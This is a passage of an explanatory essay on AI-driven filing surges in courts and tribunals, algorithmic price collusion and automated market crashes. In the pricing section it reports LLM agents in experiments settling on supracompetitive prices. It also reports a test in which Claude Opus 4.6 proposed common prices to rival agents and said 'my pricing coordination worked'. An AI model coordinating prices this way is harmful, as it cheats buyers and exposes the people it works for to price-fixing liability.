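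Comparing the average length of finished cases by filing date would have made the courts appear to be speeding up. Shah and Levy illustrate this with a court where half the cases take six months and half take 18. The average is a year for cases filed long ago but six months for finished cases filed ten months ago, because only the quick ones have finished. The study avoids this error by comparing only cases that have had the same amount of time to finish, but ordinary court statistics often cover all cases closed in a given quarter, regardless of when they were filed.

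### What the new plaintiffs gained

Before AI, judges dismissed about 60% of the self-represented cases that closed within 180 days. Afterwards they dismissed 63%, but the share would probably have risen much more if most of the new claims were hopeless. Settlements went from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed under 1%. By Shah and Levy's count, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. If a settlement usually means that the plaintiff got something, around 500 more people a quarter are getting something without a lawyer. The number of cases with lawyers didn't fall, so few of these people would otherwise have hired one, unless other plaintiffs with lawyers took their place.

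*The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate analysis of about 2.8 million federal filings, is less encouraging. It associates AI with a higher dismissal rate (61.1% against 53.6%) and no better chance of winning. Complaints with signs of AI came disproportionately from first-time filers, so a few serial litigants are unlikely to explain the rise. But the growth doesn't correspond closely to the groups with the least money, the people supporters of cheap legal help usually have in mind.

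Defendants bear some of the cost. One lawyer in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* described opponents who answered her side's filings within an hour. Shah and Levy worry particularly about public agencies, because filing now costs plaintiffs less, while the agencies' cost of responding hasn't dropped.

### British and Australian tribunals

British employment tribunals look like the queue in the last row of the table. From April to June 2026 they received 14,000 single claims, 28% more than a year earlier, and closed 6,100, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). That left 70,000 open, the most on record. Judges have warned that AI is making submissions more numerous and more complex, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Requests for interim relief,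 which can keep a dismissed worker's wages coming, have increased more than 100-fold from about 20 a year.

But AI can't be the main reason for that backlog. Judging by the official figures, the tribunals were already receiving about 10,900 single claims a quarter a year earlier and closing about 6,500, so the backlog would have grown by more than 4,000 a quarter even if claims had not increased. Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis* (2026) describes research by the Work Rights Centre that found no unprecedented surge behind the backlog.

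Appeals over welfare benefits rose by 55% in the same period, to 46,000. At hearings, 60% of claimants got the original decision changed in their favour, the same share as the year before. That rate suggests that the effort of appealing had been keeping money from people entitled to it. The average appeal closed that spring had been lodged 37 weeks earlier, before most of the increase, so the rate doesn't yet show that the extra appeals are as strong as the old ones. Immigration appeals fell by 21%, so easier drafting evidently doesn't overload every tribunal, perhaps because people can appeal only against a decision that officials have already made.

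Australia has better evidence of how much AI adds to the caseload. The Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, expected its workload to grow by over 70% in the three years to June 2026. In QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026), its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, describes telling a chatbot that he had just lost his job. Within ten minutes he had an application ready to file, and a witness statement would have taken another minute. The chatbot asked for a few basic facts and invented the rest. In iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he says "the only reasonable inference" is that AI is the principal cause of the growth.

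HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* notes that the growth is in the traditional kinds of dispute, with one group of dismissal claims up 62%. This weighs against the rival explanation that reforms since 2022 have given the Commission more kinds of dispute to handle. HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* summarises research the Commission paid for. About 40% of 408 surveyed applicants had used AI, while members of the Commission saw signs of it, from one side or both, in 50 to 75% of their cases.

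Those numbers allow a rough check on Hatcher's inference. After growth of 70%, the additional work is about 41% of the total. If only 40% of applicants use AI, AI can explain the whole increase only if hardly any of them would have applied without it, which seems unlikely. If the share is nearer 75%, AI could explain the whole increase even if about half of its users would have applied anyway. So AI probably accounts for much of the Australian growth, but these figures don't establish that it accounts for nearly all of it.

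According to the same research, applicants who accept AI's confident answers more often bring weak claims and expect too much money than those who check the answers and ask the AI to argue against them. But *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* (McNamara, 2026) reports that at least one applicant without a lawyer has won at the Commission with AI's help. The Commission's guidance, in extracts from Wolters Kluwer (2026), says that AI lowers administrative and emotional barriers that used to make some people give up before applying. Disputes that these people would once have dropped can now reach the tribunal.

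### Comments and manuscripts

Public consultations are easier to flood than courts because commenting is free and takes minutes. People have done it without language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and the New York Attorney General found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had sent more than 7.7 million under invented names. Repeated wording exposed many of the fakes, but a language model can remove that clue by writing each comment differently. Officials don't count comments as votes, but they have to address substantive points, and a model can produce those too. Checking identities would stop the invented names, but it would also deter employees who want to comment on their own industry without their boss finding out.

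Publishers have more freedom than courts or agencies to refuse submissions. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023, when it was getting five times its usual number. Shah and Levy contrast it with courts, which can't close or hire more judges at will. Scientific journals and conferences are somewhere in between. They can reject papers unread, but they depend on experts who review for free, and the number of reviewers doesn't grow with the number of submissions. Since October 2025 arXiv, the site where many researchers post papers before peer review, has refused survey articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference has already accepted them. The rule reduces submissions, but honest researchers who write such papers have to wait months for readers.

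Reviewers can save effort with AI too. Pangram Labs, which makes the detector that Shah and Levy used, classified about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. A review used to be evidence that an expert had read the paper. AI-generated reviews keep the process moving, but an editor who receives one can't be sure that anyone has read the paper.

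### Could science give way suddenly?

Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, asks whether slow pressures could bring about a sudden collapse of science as an institution, even while it publishes more than ever. He borrows a model of how metal breaks under a load that it ought to carry easily. Let ω be the damage, from 0 for a new beam to 1 for a broken one. The part that is still intact carries the whole load σ, so the stress on it is σ/(1 − ω), and damage grows at the rate

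C × (σ/(1 − ω))^ν,

where C and ν depend on the material. If ν is 3, a half-damaged beam deteriorates eight times as fast as a new one. Solving the equation for that value shows that the beam reaches half damage only after 94% of its life. The other half takes the remaining 6%.

For science, Sobkowicz proposes tracking the capacity to make discoveries, the capacity to check results, public trust, and the supply of able people. The model treats competition for grants and jobs as a load, and distrust as corrosion, which does damage even without a load. Campaigners against vaccines or climate research can target the weakest point. A second model, from ecology, adds tipping points and hysteresis. AI plays a small part in this account. It adds generated text and fake references to the literature, and people may come to rely on chatbots instead of researchers.

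This is a plan for research rather than a finding. Sobkowicz hasn't yet written the equations for how the four quantities change, and he says the data are too fragmentary to show whether science is robust or close to a tipping point. The warning indicators he wants don't exist yet. The evidence for damage is mixed. A large replication project in psychology reproduced only 36 of 97 results, but a survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries found moderately high trust in scientists, and researchers dispute the measure behind the claim that papers have become less groundbreaking. Most of these symptoms are older than ChatGPT. Science also differs from a steel beam in that journals can retract papers and funders can pay for replications. Sobkowicz allows for such repairs but expects them to take longer than the damage did.

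### Fees, disclosure and more capacity

The simplest way to make submitting harder again is to charge a fee. Mowshowitz prefers fees to paperwork because someone receives the money, while the time spent on paperwork benefits nobody. But a fee deters people who can't afford it as well as people with weak claims. US federal courts charge $405 to file a case, which didn't prevent the surge in filings. In 2013, Britain introduced much higher fees for employment claims, up to £1,200. Claims fell by about two thirds, but a smaller proportion of them succeeded, as the Supreme Court noted when it struck the fees down in 2017.

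The Australian rules that took effect on 20 October 2026 make the people filing documents do more of the checking. Anyone who prepares a document with AI must disclose this and confirm that they have checked the facts and the cited cases, and witnesses must confirm that a statement reflects their own knowledge. Lawyers must link to every case they cite, which takes seconds and exposes an invented case immediately. The Commission can disregard documents that break the rules, or dismiss the claim. Much of this depends on honesty. According to HRD, the research found that applicants disclose AI use more readily when they believe it won't count against them, so a tribunal that punished AI use as such would probably learn less about it. The rules are too new to have shown any effect on the workload.

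Tribunals can also get through cases faster. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) describes a pilot in which staff contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has replied, and try to settle the matter informally. Early results suggest that many cases can end quickly this way. The published account doesn't show whether applicants with good claims settle for less than they would have won, which would be worth knowing before other tribunals copy the pilot. The Commission is also building an AI tool that checks workplace agreements for missing or doubtful terms before a member decides on them, and is considering an AI voice agent for its helpline.

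American federal courts have fewer ways to add capacity, because current guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI and only Congress can create more judgeships. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that ban, or sending the simplest cases to magistrates or to a new court that would sort them mostly with AI. Where a backlog is already large, discouraging new claims would do little unless capacity also grew. If British employment tribunals kept closing 6,100 single claims a quarter and new ones fell from 14,000 to 5,500, they would need about 29 years to clear the 70,000 now waiting.

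## Pricing software that settles on higher prices without an agreement

When sellers stop competing, the only visible sign is higher prices, which can also come from rising costs or demand. This makes the problem harder to notice than a tribunal's backlog, which anyone can count. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is higher than competition would produce. Cartels reach such prices by agreeing on them in secret, which competition law forbids. But sellers can also keep prices high without communicating, if each expects that cutting its price would start a price war. Software that reprices within minutes may make this easier, perhaps without its owners knowing.

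### What a price cut is worth

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both charge a high price, each earns C = $150 a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns D = $200 a day until the other responds. If they compete, each earns N = $100 a day. Each station keeps its price high as long as the other does, but competes permanently after any price cut.

Let a period be the time a station takes to respond, and let d be the weight an owner puts on next period's profit compared with this period's. Keeping the price high earns C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − d) in total. Undercutting earns D once and N from then on, which is worth D + dN/(1 − d). The high price can therefore last if

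d ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

Here the threshold is 50/100, or 0.5, so an owner who values next period's profit at least half as much as this period's doesn't gain by undercutting.

Faster responses raise d without changing the threshold. An owner who may soon sell the station might value profit a year from now at only 40% of profit today. If the other station took a year to respond, d would be 0.4 and undercutting would be profitable. If it took a month, d would be 0.93. With software that responds within ten minutes, d is almost 1. A price cut then brings in about 35 cents before the other station matches it, and costs $50 a day afterwards.

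Speed matters most where undercutting is very tempting. If ten shops sell an identical product and the cheapest gets every customer, D is about ten times C and N is close to zero, so the threshold is 0.9. With two sellers the threshold is only 0.5, and two station owners who read each other's signs every morning are already far above that without any software.

The condition shows only that a high price can last. Competing is an equilibrium too, because a station loses by charging more while its neighbour competes. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory doesn't predict which outcome a particular way of setting prices will reach. Researchers have mostly tried to find out by simulation.

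### Programs that learned to charge more

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let two simulated firms set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price, corrects it after every period, and tries random prices less and less often. Each program chose among 15 prices and based its choice only on what both firms had charged in the previous period. With a production cost of 1, competition would have led to a price of about 1.47 and a monopoly to 1.93. The programs earned about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made than under competition. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, the other cut its price too, which they interpreted as punishment, and then both returned to the old level.

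Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and also got high prices, averaging about 20% above the competitive level. They then switched off the learning and tested how the programs responded to unfamiliar situations. Undercutting for one period lost money in 92% of pairs, as expected if the programs punish it. But when a program raised its price to the monopoly level, its partner usually cut its own price too, which is hard to explain as punishment. A program that planned all its prices around its partner's responses could have earned 17.5% more on average.

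Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs have stopped trying alternatives, even though some would be more profitable. If so, the pattern isn't strictly an equilibrium. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have gained by changing its behaviour while the other didn't change. Calvano and colleagues had counted about half of their runs as equilibria, but apparently checked only one price change at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced programs can reach high prices much faster, with each program responding as well as it can to the other, but only in some runs.

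Buyers pay the same price either way. A more damaging objection is that the simulated sellers learn under conditions no real shop would accept. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their programs for two million periods, which would take 38 years if each period lasted ten minutes. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that a real firm would go bankrupt or replace its managers long before its program had finished trying random prices. Collusion also weakens when the programs have more prices to choose from. With 200 prices instead of 15, the average price fell from 64% to 23% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning much.

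Other learning methods often end at competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues tested seven of them in a market where the cheapest seller gets every sale, and most pairs eventually reached the competitive price. But programs that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods. If each period lasts ten minutes, even 100,000 periods take almost two years, and buyers would overpay in the meantime. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any number of Q-learning sellers can stay at prices above the competitive level, and it gives a minimum probability that such prices emerge.

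### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its price more often.

Margins rose by 28% where two stations competed locally and both had adopted pricing software, according to the 2025 survey. They didn't rise where only one of the two had adopted it. They also didn't change at stations with no local competitor, though software that simply predicted demand better should have helped those stations too. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, the increase took a couple of years, about as long as human petrol sellers took to reach high prices together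 in an earlier study.

The delay could mean that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, or that owners watched their profits and adjusted the settings. Prices alone aren't enough to tell which happened. The study still shows that the problem occurs outside simulations too.

### Language models as shopkeepers

Language models don't need years of training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in much the same market as Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or price wars.

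In 42 runs of 300 periods each, the agents reached prices above the competitive level. If they set a price every ten minutes, 300 periods would take about two days. When the instructions repeated that profit came first, the two firms together earned close to what a monopoly would have. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set much higher prices, so its written reasoning was at least part of the cause. The main result held when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. Dou and colleagues reported similar behaviour among simulated trading programs.

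Those experiments mostly paired similar agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, using the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its competitor's prices | 7% |
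| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The condition on d predicts the drop from 22% to 10%, since an impatient seller gives little weight to a future price war. A seller that can't see its competitor's prices can't reliably punish a price cut, which explains the 7%. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the poor results of mixed pairs may also explain why German margins rose only where every local competitor used software. But the three-seller result suggests that adding one more competitor may not solve the problem.

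Small technical choices also affect whether pricing agents keep prices high. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that chose a price every period from a full list of past prices could keep prices high even when the products were identical, while agents that received summaries of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. Someone who knew the model and had read its instructions couldn't have predicted which would happen.

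*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) argues that the move from human to AI pricing is a switch from competition to collusion, because software can process every past price in milliseconds and carry out punishments without relenting. The experiments with four and five sellers make such a complete switch look unlikely. People also make collusion harder. In an experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could hand their pricing to a program, but they often overrode it or undercut other people's programs, and there was only limited evidence of collusion.

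Some buyers might even gain from pricing software. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that prices may be lower when the software also bids for advertising, because sellers who stop outbidding each other for ads have lower costs.

### Why nobody in the shop can tell

A customer in the repeated Calvano experiment would have paid about 1.78 and could not have told from that price alone that competition would have produced 1.47. To work that out, the customer would need to know the sellers' costs, estimate how demand responds to price, and preferably have a similar market without the software for comparison. Assad and colleagues had unusually good price records and still had to guess which sellers were using the software.

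The seller may not know why prices are high either. A shop owner whose profits rise after installing a pricing program will probably conclude that the program works well. To find the reason for the high prices, the owner would have to know how competitors would respond to a price cut, and sales records can't show the effects of cuts that nobody made. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore want firms to test pricing programs before using them, for example by pairing each with programs it hasn't encountered before.

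Competition law adds a difficulty because a violation generally requires an agreement. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and two sellers who independently respond to each other's public prices haven't made one. Officials have tried to discourage firms from blaming their software. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, whom Fish and colleagues quote, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Such warnings may lead to better record-keeping, but they don't make a high price illegal.

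Legal caution can make collusion harder to study. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises clients not to publish anything about their pricing tools, in case regulators treat such disclosures as communication with competitors. Researchers need that information to find out which sellers use which software.

Some AI agents leave evidence of an agreement. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to competing agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked." The same messages between human managers would look like ordinary price-fixing. An investigator with access to them could detect this collusion far more easily than collusion between programs that only track each other's prices.

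### RealPage and shared data

The largest American dispute over pricing software involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the US Department of Justice alleges that competing landlords agreed to share confidential data through the software, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy, and that RealPage designed it to align their rents. The programs in the simulations had no such data, only public prices and their own results. Each landlord had also signed a contract to use RealPage's software, which gave the government agreements to challenge.

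Economists had some evidence that landlords with pricing software charged higher rents. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) summarises work by Calder-Wang and Kim, who collected landlords' decisions to adopt the software from 2005 to 2019 by hand. Landlords who used it also adjusted their rents more closely to market conditions. That could be a benefit of good forecasting, so higher average rents don't prove coordination.

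The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a judge had approved it in May 2026. With limited exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data when recommending a rent. Any confidential data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old and can't come from active leases. RealPage can't stop landlords from overriding a recommendation, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years. The company paid no damages in that case and, as WSOC-TV reported, didn't have to admit wrongdoing.

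Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a court has approved settlements of those claims. The defendants denied wrongdoing. Several states are still pursuing their own cases. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, they have asked a federal court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement leaves nothing to decide. Because the main cases settled, four years of litigation have changed how the software works without producing a ruling on whether the software was legal.

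New laws mostly address shared software too. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to pricing tools that two or more sellers use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using these tools as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others into following them. New York forbids landlords from setting rents with software that gathers and analyses data from several owners. *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (Terziev and Gulker, 2026) argues that such legislation is fragmented and vague, so companies can't be sure what is legal. Even a clear ban on sharing data would not cover two shops whose separate programs learn from public prices.

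Laws against "surveillance pricing" address a different problem, which is companies using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. New York's city council voted to ban the practice in November 2026, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. A seller could obey that law and still charge every customer the same price, set above the competitive level.

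### How long it took, and whether prices can fall again

Assad and colleagues circulated their first results in 2020, about three years after the software spread, and few markets have price records as good as Germany's. American landlords had been adopting pricing software since the period that Calder-Wang and Kim studied, which began in 2005. Renters filed their lawsuits 17 years later, in 2022.

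Fish and colleagues gave an early warning about language models. They ran their main experiment in the winter of 2023–24, and they report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have since adopted generative AI for pricing. Keppo and colleagues say these uses are too recent for large studies of real prices. The experiments show what to look for, but regulators would still need to know which sellers use such agents, what data the agents have and what the products cost.

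High prices between learning programs look fairly easy to disturb. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate runs and didn't let them keep learning, the price increase shrank by 80%. Calvano and colleagues had earlier tried new pairings in which the programs could keep learning. The extra profit fell from 85% of the monopoly gain to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. If each period lasted ten minutes, 50,000 periods would take about a year. A regulator who ordered two firms to replace their programs might therefore have to repeat the order.

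Removing the software would restore competition only where the high price depended on it. If sellers respond so slowly by hand that d falls below the threshold, undercutting becomes profitable again. But if d is still above the threshold, the high price can outlast the software (hysteresis), and sellers who have seen how profitable that price is have little reason to give it up. The two petrol stations, for example, could keep their prices up by reading each other's signs every morning.

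Something similar could happen with rents, though it is too soon to tell. RealPage's software now has to rely mainly on a landlord's own records, which include years of rents that the old software helped set, and on public information, including asking rents at neighboring buildings.

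## Automated trading and sudden market crashes

If people can catch an automated breakdown early and reverse it anywhere, they should be able to do so on a modern stock or futures exchange. Regulators there can find out who sold what to whom, to the second, whereas they can see what German petrol stations charge but not which of them use pricing software. The exchange can also halt all trading at once.

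### Why buyers stay in a market

A market is liquid if people can sell a lot quickly without pushing the price down much. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so intermediaries buy from whoever wants to sell now and resell soon afterwards.

Suppose an intermediary buys a share for $99.99 and usually resells it for $100.01 a few seconds later, but loses $1 if the other buyers leave in the meantime. The intermediary makes money on average only if the chance of that loss is below about 2%. One who thinks the chance is 3% will therefore leave, which makes staying riskier for everyone else. A liquid market is an equilibrium because each intermediary expects the others to stay, but a market that everyone has left is also an equilibrium.

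Even a liquid market can absorb only a limited amount of selling at once. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, draws on a theory by Huang and Wang in which intermediaries have to pay to be present in the market all day, so they keep too little capacity for a rare, very large sale. When one comes, the price has to fall far enough to make the extra risk worth taking.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

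In the Flash Crash, US share indices that were already down by over 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC (2010), the agencies that regulate American futures and shares. Much of it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index.

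The market had been weakening for hours, as investors worried about European government debt. The orders waiting to buy E-minis shrank much faster than prices fell:

| Time | Waiting orders to buy E-minis | Prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early morning | nearly $6 billion | – |
| 2:30 p.m. | $2.65 billion | Dow Jones index down about 2.5% on the day |
| 2:45:27 p.m. | about $58 million | E-mini down more than 5% since 2:41 |

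At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. In an earlier sale, handled partly by hand, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes.

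The program sold more when trading was heavy, as if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. For example, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 1,800 in the next. If other programs passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, it would sell 3,600, even though no new buyers wanted to keep any.

Something similar happened that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very rapidly, bought many of the first contracts and built a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the price fell 3%. They then traded mostly with one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell another 1.7%.

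At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it was designed to act when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points, roughly 0.6% at the time. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction, so buy orders could build up before any buyer was committed to a trade.

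When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program sold the remaining 40,000 or so contracts by about 2:51, mostly during the recovery. The market could evidently absorb the order once buyers had returned, though the lower price must also have helped attract them.

### Shares for a penny

Trouble in individual shares began at about 2:45, as the E-mini reached its lowest point. Many firms' systems paused automatically after sudden price changes, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They didn't know whether the prices were errors, or whether exchanges would later cancel one side of a pair of trades and leave their firms exposed. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. A significant number of firms withdrew completely, and some went back to trading by hand but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume.

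Orders to buy or sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that firms post only to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, although more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price.

Pauses by individual firms and pauses by the exchange had opposite effects. A firm that pauses its own system protects itself but takes a buyer out of the market. When an exchange pauses trading for everyone, no one has to fear that others are leaving first.

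### A full record and a long argument

Kirilenko and colleagues found that on the day of the crash, high-frequency traders traded much as they had on the three previous days, rather than panicking. The study sorted over 15,000 accounts by their behaviour and classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Their combined holding never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and that of the slower intermediaries never exceeded 1,500. During the crash, investors with longer horizons were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than similar investors wanted to buy. The intermediaries' normal limits were too small to absorb the difference, so the crash could happen without any program malfunctioning.

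The slower intermediaries did change their behaviour during the crash. High-frequency traders' speed may have made it less attractive for them to stay in the market. On the days before the crash, prices tended to rise just after high-frequency traders bought, which fits a theory that fast programs profit from slower traders' outdated prices.

Researchers still disagreed about the fund's role. The market-data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders to sell immediately, which would make it less likely to have caused the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of this kind. Easley and colleagues found abnormal trading patterns in the hours before the crash, but they published this finding afterwards, too late for it to serve as a warning.

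In April 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders and cancelling them before they can trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. According to Fortune (2015), US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) states that Sarao later admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May, the day of the crash. A court ordered him to pay over $38 million.

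But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's summary of their study, *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. They blamed market conditions and the way the fund carried out its sale. His orders could still have added to the imbalance without causing the crash.

### Many firms with the same model

The fund's program followed a fixed rule. AI could make trading programs safer, for example by helping them distinguish high trading volume from high demand. It could also make different firms' programs more alike. If many firms build on a few pre-trained models or the same data, their programs may sell at the same moment. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, discussed this danger in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities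 in the Financial Sector* (2025).

Suppose 100 firms each sell on one day in ten. If they decide independently, about ten sell on a typical day, and more than 20 sell on only about one day in 1,200. If they all follow the same model, all 100 sell on the same one day in ten. The average is ten firms a day in both cases, so a supervisor who watched only the average would see no difference. A supervisor who knew which firms shared a model could check whether they tended to sell together.

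Faster reactions would leave people less time to intervene. A program that reads a news report and sells within a second can finish before a person has opened the report. But another program might calculate just as quickly that the price had fallen too far, and buy. Speed is therefore most dangerous when the programs are so similar that none is likely to buy while the others sell.

So far there is little evidence of harm. The Financial Stability Board found few signs that AI-driven correlations had affected market outcomes. It did cite a paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests enough investors relied on ChatGPT for its outages to affect trading, but not that they were all making the same trades.

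### Programs that learn to hold back

Trading programs might also learn to stop competing, as pricing programs have in simulations. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few programs have information about an asset's true value that other traders lack. When one of these programs buys heavily, it pushes the price up towards that value, which leaves less profit for the other informed programs. Together they earn the most if they all trade cautiously, but each could increase its own profit by trading a little more.

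The programs used Q-learning and remembered only the previous period's price and value, yet they learned to avoid trading aggressively. When there was little random trading and prices didn't track the asset's value too closely, they learned a form of punishment. If the price moved far from its usual level, they all traded aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits.

Heavy random trading makes such punishment unworkable, because a strange price may be due to chance. The programs still learned to trade cautiously, through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Aggressive strategies produce large gains and losses by luck. After a big loss, a program tends to abandon the strategy, so it never gathers the later results that would offset the bad luck. After a big gain, it keeps using the strategy, and the good luck averages out. Over time, this eliminates aggressive strategies,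 even profitable ones.

In both cases the market became less liquid and prices revealed less about the asset's value. A smaller sale is enough to exhaust the buyers in a less liquid market, so programs that quietly hold back from trading could make a sudden crash more likely, although the simulations didn't test this.

All the programs in the study used the same algorithm with the same settings, which helped them collude but wasn't essential. Dou and colleagues argue that firms would have little reason to switch to a better algorithm, because competitors would follow and the profits would disappear. Their argument seems doubtful for a hedge fund that expects to stay ahead of competitors for a year.

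*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to the word "collusion" because the programs have no agreement and no intent. This distinction matters in court, but the traders on the other side lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called. A bigger limitation is that the Wharton study is a proof of concept with simple programs. Regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, but this doesn't show that real programs have learned to collude.

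### What supervisors can see

The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most collected some data on how financial firms use AI. Fewer than half did so every year, and none more often. Only a few gathered anything on whether AI makes firms trade alike. The FSB acknowledged that direct indicators, such as measures of how AI models interact or results from stress tests, weren't available. It had already noted in 2017 that this risk is hard to monitor.

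Counting the firms that share a model is difficult. Some firms that modify a purchased model report it as a third party's, while others call it their own. Firms whose business depends on AI may also be the least willing to describe it. The Financial Stability Board suggests indirect measures, such as the number of firms using each popular model and how far AI trades without human approval. The International Monetary Fund has counted patent applications for AI in algorithmic trading, but these show what firms are inventing rather than what they use.

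In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI, covering governance, cyber risk and outside suppliers (TechInformed, *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). The FSB has since finalised them, but they aren't an international standard. Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB didn't design them for the risks of the most advanced models, although some would help with those risks.

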